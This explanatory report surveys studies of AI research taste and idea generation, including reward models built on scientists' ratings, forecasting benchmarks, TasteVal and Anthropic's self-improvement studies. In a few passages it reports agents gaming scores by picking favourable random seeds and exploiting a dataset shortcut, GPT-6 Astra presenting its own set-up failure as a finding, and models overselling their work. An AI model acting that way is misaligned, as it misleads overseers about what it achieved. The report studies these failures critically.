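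An ordinary reviewer has less reason to search like this. The reviewers in the 2024 comparison spent about half an hour on each proposal, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to an existing paper as evidence that an idea was not new. High novelty scores may therefore partly reflect gaps in the reviewers' reading.

The 24 per cent figure could be too low, because experts can miss a source, or too high, because experts told to look for similarities may be quick to call an idea borrowed. A determined search would also find predecessors for some human proposals. Either way, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to reward novelty automatically. In controlled experiments, Gupta and Pruthi found that plagiarism detectors did not adequately catch ideas that a language model had deliberately copied. A model trained to pass such a detector could raise its score by disguising its sources better.

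### Scientists rate ideas about their own work

Reviewers might judge an idea better if they knew the problem thoroughly. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked scientists to rate hypotheses about questions from the scientists' own recent papers.

The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers removed background text that came too close to those hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and the remaining background. Each author received five clearly different proposals and rated them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists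 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The scientists preferred safe ideas. When a scientist rated one of two otherwise equal proposals a point more probable on the nine-point scale, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point for feasibility was associated with an increase of 0.13 points, and an extra point for novelty with 0.12.

They also preferred ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues computed a score for how closely each proposal resembled the author's own hypotheses, with identical texts scoring 1. An increase of 0.1 in this score was associated with a probability rating about 0.34 points higher and a novelty rating about 0.32 points lower. It was also associated with a 0.13-point increase in willingness to pursue the proposal, with the other ratings held constant.

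This preference isn't necessarily a bias, because the authors had already studied their own hypotheses and may have had evidence that similar ones were true. They may also have had the right equipment and skills to pursue their own ideas. But these reasons apply to a particular scientist and don't make an idea more valuable to science. A reward that copied the preference would steer a model towards work already under way.

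Highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue any of the proposals, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. All the participants knew that AI had written the proposals, so the study can't separate their opinions of the ideas from their opinions of the source. The earlier comparison avoided this problem by using blind reviews.

The models also rarely predicted that something would have no effect. The human authors did so in 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6 per cent of those papers, none of the models made such a prediction. These hypotheses can be important, as the failure to detect motion through the aether showed. Publication bias in the training data may partly explain why the models rarely suggest them. Among 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts that reported a null finding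 had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether AI caused the fall.

### Can a model learn to rate ideas as scientists do?

Three judge models rated the same proposals as the scientists, using the same instructions. None of the models' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models rated almost every proposal in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

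Two of the judge models rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support this. Judge models may be poor at assessing novelty more generally. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

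Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scientists' ratings. The model gives each hypothesis a score s, and training adjusts the scores to fit the scientists' choices between pairs of hypotheses, i and j:

P(the scientist prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that the scientist prefers i. The researchers also pushed the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more. They tested the model on pairs it had not seen in training:

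| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The reported advantage over models that score each idea separately is up to 27 per cent in relative terms, or about 14 percentage points on average. The lead over o4-mini Deep Research is only 3 to 8 points when that model chooses between two ideas directly. That model was less stable, however, because judge models' direct comparisons changed when the researchers reworded the question without altering its meaning. All three judge models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

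The trained model's score was also higher than the 61 per cent agreement between independent reviewers at 46 academic conferences, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the reviewers judged whole papers and the model compared short hypotheses. In principle, a model can predict a reviewer's opinion better than another reviewer can, because training on many people's ratings averages out their individual quirks.

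The model did learn more than a general impression of quality. Versions trained only on novelty ratings scored between 41 and 49 per cent at predicting feasibility, so the scientists were clearly rating novelty and feasibility differently. But every label was an opinion, and nobody tested the 25,139 proposals, so the model's 67 per cent accuracy on probability means that it often predicts which hypothesis a scientist will believe. This is useful information about truth if scientists' beliefs are well informed, but the model will also learn any mistake they share, such as physicists' former belief in the aether.

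Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures current taste and will need updating as fields change. Its training data also included few hypotheses that predict no effect, because the models that wrote the proposals rarely produced them. Its scores for such hypotheses are especially doubtful as a result.

Researchers could check whether the model recognises good hypotheses by having it score a set of untested ones, testing a random sample of them and comparing the results with its scores. Comparing the results with the scientists' own ratings as well would show whether the model had lost any information the scientists had.

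### Forecasts that experiments can score

A forecast of an experimental result is easier to evaluate than a rating because it can eventually be checked against the actual result. The main danger is that a model may already have read that result.

The broadest comparison of models with experts is *SciPredict* by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026). Specialists wrote 405 questions based on experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Each question describes the set-up and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. To keep known results out of the test, Sehwag and colleagues used only papers published after 31 March 2025 and turned off web search. The cutoff is less effective for newer models such as GPT-5.2, whose training data could include these papers, but the scores were too low to suggest much leakage.

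The 15 models answered between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions correctly, and experts working in their own specialities answered about 20 per cent correctly. Both groups did poorly. Two fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would score roughly 10 to 13 per cent overall if each had one right answer.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 5 per cent of the time when they thought only an experiment could settle the question, and about 80 per cent of the time when they thought reasoning was enough. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent regardless of their stated confidence. But the models did better on the questions that experts considered predictable, so an expert could help decide which of a model's forecasts to trust.

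But experts rarely made confident forecasts, so a laboratory would still have to run most of its experiments. The experts' overall accuracy was 20 per cent. If it was at least 5 per cent in every group of questions, at most a fifth of the questions can have been in the group with 80 per cent accuracy.

Training on past results can improve forecasts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of AI research ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and added a system that searched for related papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was newer than the model's training cut-off, and the search could not retrieve papers published after that date.

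The trained system chose correctly in 77 per cent of the test pairs. Untrained models scored close to 50 per cent, but this probably understates their ability. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a model as wrong if its choice changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25 per cent under that rule.

They also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 harder pairs. The system was right on 29 of these (64.4 per cent), while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9 per cent). The difference is promising, but the sample is small. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic once the results were known would have given 60 per cent.

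The system's accuracy was similar whether or not the newer idea had performed better. This counts against the explanation that it had only learned to favour newer ideas, which it might have learned from conference papers because they mostly report methods that worked. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished results for 35 ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues' project, and it was right 63.6 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that the system can predict results, because none of these results had appeared online.

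Newer models can make useful forecasts without special training, at least for small changes to machine-learning programs. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past competitions. One proposal added a second model and averaged the two models' predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes, and its forecasts shared about half their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49).

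Performance varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying abusive comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues had no expert forecasts for comparison. To get a wide range of outcomes, they also asked that half the changes make the program worse. A real shortlist would probably be harder to rank, because it would contain only changes that somebody expected to help.

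*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) offers a stricter test of whether forecasts work on results the model can't have seen. Models read researchers' published plans for trials and predicted the effects. The study used only results that first became public after each model's training cut-off, excluded trials with earlier public findings and gave the models no web access. The models could also flag any result they remembered.

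GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 effects from 21 papers was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Small errors are partly to be expected because most effects were small, but Astra's average squared error was also about half that of always predicting no effect. The models' 80 per cent ranges contained the true result roughly as often as they should, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The calibration was much better than Sehwag and colleagues found in the natural sciences, though the models, questions and methods all differ. Vivalt did not collect expert forecasts for the same trials, so the study can't show whether Astra would forecast more accurately than an economist.

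### Which judgements could serve as a reward?

Having experts rate every idea would take too much time for large-scale training. The participants in Bao and colleagues' survey took about 15 minutes to rate five ideas, or three minutes each. DeepSeek graded about nine million answers in its first GRPO experiment, and rating that many ideas at the same pace would take 450,000 hours. Developers would instead have to train a model to imitate the experts' ratings, as they do in RLHF.

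The value of any such score depends on its correlation with an idea's real quality. Suppose scores and quality are both normally distributed, and a laboratory picks the highest-scoring of 100 ideas. If the correlation is 0.7, about what Opus 5.5 achieved on changes to machine-learning programs, that idea would be as good on average as the best of 16 ideas picked at random and tested. If the correlation is 0.35, it would be about as good as the best of three.

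Judge models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.35 with scientists' opinions, and their correlation with real quality could be lower, so they are poor substitutes for an experiment. A model trained on scientists' ratings is better suited to removing ideas that specialists would consider impractical or implausible. But the ratings in the execution study barely correlated with later results, so there is little reason yet to use such a model to pick the best of the remaining ideas.

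Using any of these scores to train a model is riskier than using it once to sort a list, because all the studies measured accuracy on ideas that had not been optimised to score well. A model rewarded for writing proposals that scientists prefer would probably learn to write safe, familiar ones, whether or not they were worth testing. As with rubric rewards, its score could keep rising while its ideas got worse, and nobody would notice without experiments.

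Forecasts are the most promising of these rewards because experiments can correct them. Wen and colleagues propose using their forecasting system to reward models that generate ideas. To do this safely, a developer would need to keep testing some of the new ideas, including ones with low forecasts, and retrain the forecaster on the results. This is practical in machine learning, where many experiments take hours. In biology, a model could produce thousands of new ideas before the first results were available to correct the forecaster.

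A reward for ideas that are likely to be true would also favour obvious ones. If a reliable forecast gives a hypothesis a 95 per cent chance of being true, a conclusive test yields on average only 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the chance is 50 per cent. Vivalt raises a similar concern about economics, asking what researchers gain from trials whose results a model can already predict. A developer could instead reward ideas whose results are hard to forecast, but many trivial questions also have unpredictable answers, so someone would still have to judge which answers are worth having.

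## How is research taste measured?

Research taste is skill at deciding, over months of work, which problem to tackle, which experiment to run next and what to conclude from each result. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure it in language models, divides it into strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it).

Nobody can mark a research decision right or wrong when it is made, and a sensible experiment may still fail, so evaluators measure a proxy. *TastyBench* compares rankings of 38 papers with how quickly the papers collect citations, but citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses AI safety researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals, so, like other ratings of untested ideas, it measures what experts like. Some newer tests instead use the results of carrying out the decisions.

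### Taste as saved computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste by how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result, because good decisions reduce the number of experiments needed. A researcher who reaches the same result as another in half the computing time has twice the taste by this measure. The results, published in October 2026, cover 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

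They keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on the solutions, but they published an example they did not use in the test. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, averaged over the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share would mean training on the Zulu text between four and five times. It is hard to work out in advance whether this would help, but the researcher can find out by training the model and scoring it.

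A model could do well on such a task just by programming well. To prevent this, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model they are testing describes each experiment in words and interprets the results, while a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the programs. The experts worked through the same coding agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, or after 120 hours in total.

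At least two experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading about the field. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. A model's compute multiplier is

computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. They count all 40 hours of the weaker attempt, but only the hours the stronger attempt took to reach that score. Suppose the expert reaches 80 points after 10 hours and finishes on 100 after 40, and a model makes two attempts:

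- **A strong attempt** reaches 100 points after 20 hours and finishes on 110. The comparison is at 100 points, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2.
- **A weak attempt** finishes on 80 points after 40 hours. The comparison is at 80 points, so the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

They combine attempts using the geometric mean, so that being twice as fast and being half as fast cancel out. Here it is √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71, while an ordinary average, 1.125, would make this model look better than the expert. Any attempt that ended below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier however bad it was, so they compare the oldest models with GPT-4 instead and convert the result.

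The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, which corresponds to reaching in about 17 hours a score that took the expert 40 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including salary. The 95 per cent interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, and eight tasks are too few to average that out. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for every model and the experts barely changed its result.

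The baseline is demanding. It compares the average of a model's six attempts at a task with the best of about three experts, so a typical expert would have a multiplier below 1. Splitting the work between two agents does not seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it only directed the experiments and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error.

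### Two trends in the same results

Among leading models, the compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn found no statistically significant acceleration in the models' final scores. These doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, on a scale where a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

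Both trends can be right, because progress on a task usually slows as an attempt goes on. Suppose every doubling of computing time adds 5 points to the score, and an expert scores 100 after 40 hours. A model that is always 5 points ahead reaches 100 in 20 hours, for a multiplier of 2, and scores 105 after the full 40. A model that is always 10 points ahead reaches 100 in 10 hours, for a multiplier of 4, and scores 110 after the full 40. The second model's multiplier is twice the first's, but its final score is less than 5 per cent higher.

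In this example, even a sharp acceleration in the multiplier would cause only a slight acceleration in final scores, which a sample of 20 models might not reveal. The lack of a significant break is weak evidence that final performance did not speed up at all, but it is a good reason not to read the three-month figure as a doubling in research quality. A company short of chips will care most about the time saved, but the final scores are more relevant to whether AI can find what people could not.

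The three-month doubling time is also based on less than a year of model releases, or about three doublings. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different set of tasks, computing budget, coding agent or group of experts could change both the multipliers and the doubling time.

### With the problem and the score supplied

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem for every task, so the test doesn't measure strategic taste. They also deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, whereas researchers at AI companies usually have to devise their own measure of progress.

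Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models rely on a ready-made score by making harder versions of four tasks, in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but saw neither the score nor how to calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

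Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that portion often predicted its hidden scores poorly. Building a good proxy for a hidden test is part of research taste too, but the standard version of the tasks doesn't require it.

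The tasks also didn't require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most either tuned an existing recipe or combined published components, and a few modified a component. None of these submissions, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts, contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either. Of those, 20 per cent were tuned recipes, 72 per cent were combinations and 8 per cent were modifications. These figures don't show that models are less inventive than people, because working for forty hours on one chip may simply favour known methods.

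The experts were better at drawing conclusions. The strongest ones used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so, like the self-rewriting models that Hu and Tang studied, it risked building on lucky results.

More thinking between experiments might help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do this, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. Accurate predictions would save computing time by letting researchers skip experiments whose results they already know. In a separate test, models predicted scores in 1,173 experiments. The newest models' errors were about halfway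 between those from guessing that the next score would equal the last one and the minimum that random variation allows.

### Choosing the next step

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test that used real research sessions instead of specially designed tasks. Between January and March, Anthropic's researchers had worked with Claude in these sessions on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track.

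Various Claude models saw a researcher's session up to a certain point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time (plus or minus about 8 percentage points) for Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026.

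Anthropic points out that it deliberately chose moments where the human decision had room for improvement, so these figures do not mean that the models had better judgement than the researchers. Almost any new suggestion has a good chance of beating a step that went wrong, and the same researcher might have done better on a second try. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time.

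The two results allow a rough estimate for ordinary work. If a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the judge would prefer the model's proposal in a share of cases equal to

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If one decision in five is a detour, this comes to about 29 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only if more than two thirds of decisions are detours. The estimate is crude because many real decisions probably fall between the two groups, but it suggests that the researchers still chose better overall.

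The judge's assessments may also be biased. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge could see where the researcher's step had led but had to imagine the outcome of the model's. This favours the model when the researcher's step was a detour, and the researcher when the step worked. The judge may also have favoured proposals from other Claude models. The 20 per cent result rules out a judge that always prefers Claude, but not a smaller bias.

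A more capable model might not be a fairer judge. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own work and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Anthropic could measure this bias by having people judge a sample of the same moments without knowing the source of each proposal.

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same human mistakes. Anthropic presents the human choice mainly as a baseline for comparing models over time.

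### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models assignments from its own employees' jobs, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. People marked each output by the share of the criteria for human work that it met. Epoch would be content to automate a task if a model scored 100 per cent on it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 results, which covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues caution that this does not mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement.

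In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though they roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

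Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which could explain why they settled for first attempts. It also suggests that such models may be unreliable judges, since they failed to recognise better work even when they could compare it with their own.

Epoch's marking covers more of a researcher's job than a single score does, but it mixes taste with skills such as writing and graphic design. The tasks also come from one organisation, and they change as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough. This keeps the test difficult, but the results leave out work that models can usually do already.

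### Rediscovering what people found later

Evaluators can also test whether a model can independently make a discovery that was published after its training cut-off. Bo Jiang's *HindSight* (2026), which Jaffe and Sherburn cite, matches ideas written by models to high-impact papers that appeared later. This approach gives no credit to good ideas that nobody has pursued, and someone still has to decide when two ideas are the same.

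*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) avoids the matching problem by comparing how well techniques perform. Its test, InnovationEval, asks AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique that performs as well as one from a recent paper the agents have never seen. The first version uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. An agent's technique can be quite different from SDPO, as long as it produces a similar improvement.

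The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI research, but will claim that it can.

This tests discovery more directly than the Google AI co-scientist's match with an unpublished finding, because an experiment measures how good the idea is.

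But SDPO is only one discovery, and models might come closer to matching another. The test will also become outdated, because newer models' training data will include the SDPO paper. Evaluators will need to keep finding recent discoveries, and the difficulty of each version will depend on which discovery they choose.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What the model decides | Measure of success | Best result |
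|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Which experiments to run on a set problem | Computing time needed to match an expert | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline |
| Anthropic's next-step study | What to do next at a moment when a researcher went astray | A Claude model's preference, knowing how the session ended | Preferred 64% of the time |
| Hong's work tasks | How to complete an assignment | Human marking against an employee standard | No task met the standard |
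| InnovationEval | What new technique to try | Share of a later human discovery's gains | 15% |

Models can use computing time more efficiently than experts, yet they got only 15 per cent of the way to a human discovery, partly because the two results rest on different comparisons. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with experts who had the same 40 hours of computing. Owen and Bye compared agents with SDPO, a published success, and readers don't know how many other researchers looked for a similar improvement and failed. For a fair comparison, Owen and Bye would need experts who had not read the SDPO paper to attempt the task with the same budget as the agents.

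The kind of work probably matters too. Combining known methods was enough to do well on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, while InnovationEval requires a technique that is new to the model. A model could be very efficient at improving a score with familiar techniques and still be poor at inventing new ones.

The tests agree more on how models interpret results. Fable 5.1 rarely checked whether an improvement was due to chance, GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its set-up for a finding, and the models in Hong's November test struggled to identify the main findings. These problems appeared in two quite different settings, so they are unlikely to come from the design of a single test. They matter more when there is no reliable score to expose a wrong conclusion.

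Strategic taste remains the least tested part of research taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hong and colleagues observed almost the opposite at Epoch, where models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

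Different standards may explain this. A direction can be promising enough for a research group to consider without being better than a leading scholar's questions, and a proposed study may look good but lack the detail needed to carry it out. The political scientist's questions also had an advantage because they had already led to published research. Somebody would have to spend time and money answering the models' questions to find out whether they were worth asking.

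## Does hard-to-verify work limit AI self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. How soon it could happen depends partly on how much of AI research can be checked quickly and easily. A developer can time a training program in minutes and measure a new model's loss (its error in predicting text) or benchmark scores soon after training it. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a team chose the right problem or whether a surprising result should be trusted.

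Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar distinction, reporting that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that the least verifiable part of AI research is probably making decisions about large experiments. A company gets only a few tries at its biggest training runs, so neither a person nor a model can practise on thousands of them.

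### Research that comes with a score

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the figure does not mean that real training runs have become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task.

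A second result comes from a more open-ended problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(score of the method − score of the weak model) / (score with correct labels − score of the weak model)

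If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model scores 80 per cent when trained on correct labels, a method that reaches 70 per cent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five more days, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They could build on the researchers' versions of the published methods, and they probably put in several times as many hours. The comparison therefore shows what a cheap team of agents can add to a week of human work, but it is weaker evidence of which is better hour for hour.

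The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues found them picking favourable random seeds, so the optimiser's curse may have inflated some scores. On a mathematics dataset, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

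The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 78 per cent of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's judgements was too simple, and they tried only one method. Still, the agents' success came in a setting where each training run took less than two hours, and it did not clearly carry over to one where tests were much more expensive.

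People chose the problem and how to score the results, and gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction. A second team of agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, says the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively, since proposing directions was the only meaningful role left to a person in this work.

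### How much a slow part holds back the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 10 of those days on judgements that AI doesn't speed up, and AI makes the other 90 days of work 10 times faster. The project now takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never run more than 10 times faster.

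In general, if a share h of the work keeps its old speed and the rest runs k times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share at the old speed | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

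Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of research tasks, because only then could output grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

The formula also shows that a large speedup in one task may do little to speed up research overall. If a company devotes 5 per cent of its research effort to making training code faster, doing that task 52 times faster speeds up its research overall by only about 5 per cent.

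An overall speedup also limits how much of the work can still be slow. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. If that were accurate and meant they worked 4 times as fast, at most a quarter of their work could still be done at the old speed. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

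Anthropic has already run into one bottleneck of this kind. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and people could not review it fast enough. (Anthropic says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.)

Like human judgement, large training runs limit how much AI can speed up a project, because they take weeks however quickly AI writes the code for them. Suppose judgement takes 10 of the project's 100 days, waiting for training runs takes 20, and AI does the remaining 70 days' work 10 times faster. The project then takes 37 days. It would take 28 if AI could also make the judgements 10 times faster and just as well. In such a project, a shortage of computing power would hold back progress more than hard-to-verify work does.

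### Can many cheap experiments replace taste?

The calculation treats judgement as a fixed task that somebody has to complete. A company might make up for worse judgement by running more experiments. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, suggests letting models try many things, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, and then filtering the findings. He would have the models replicate the most interesting results many times to check them.

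A company can make up for a model's low success rate by running more experiments, but only if each one is cheap enough. If a model's experiments succeed a tenth as often as an expert's, the company can easily pay for ten times as many when each takes an hour on one chip, but not when each takes thousands of chips for a month.

Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, but small experiments are proxies, and their results may not carry over, as the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 shows. Greenblatt thinks companies can reduce this problem by improving these predictions and by training smaller models, which allows more rounds of trial and error. He believes companies already do this to some extent, and that it is one reason their models have not grown as much as people expected.

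Repeating an experiment guards against luck, but it doesn't expose a mistake that recurs every time. An agent that exploits a pattern in a dataset, as Wen and colleagues' agents did in mathematics, will get the same good score on every repeat, so the mistake will go unnoticed unless somebody suspects the dataset.

Filtering can also add to the human work. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Suppose that, in the original 100-day project, running more experiments triples the time people spend deciding which results to trust, from 10 days to 30. With 9 days of AI work, the project takes 39 days, which is 2.6 times as fast as before AI. If the human work had stayed at 10 days, the project would have been 5.3 times as fast.

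### Is the human share fixed?

The human share can also shrink as AI takes over some of the judging. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. This relieves human reviewers of only some of their work.

Some measures of judgement are improving quickly. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. But another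 Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, and current models tend to oversell their work, so the exact rate is uncertain. The next-step study and TasteVal also show rapid improvement in research taste, though people supplied the problem in both.

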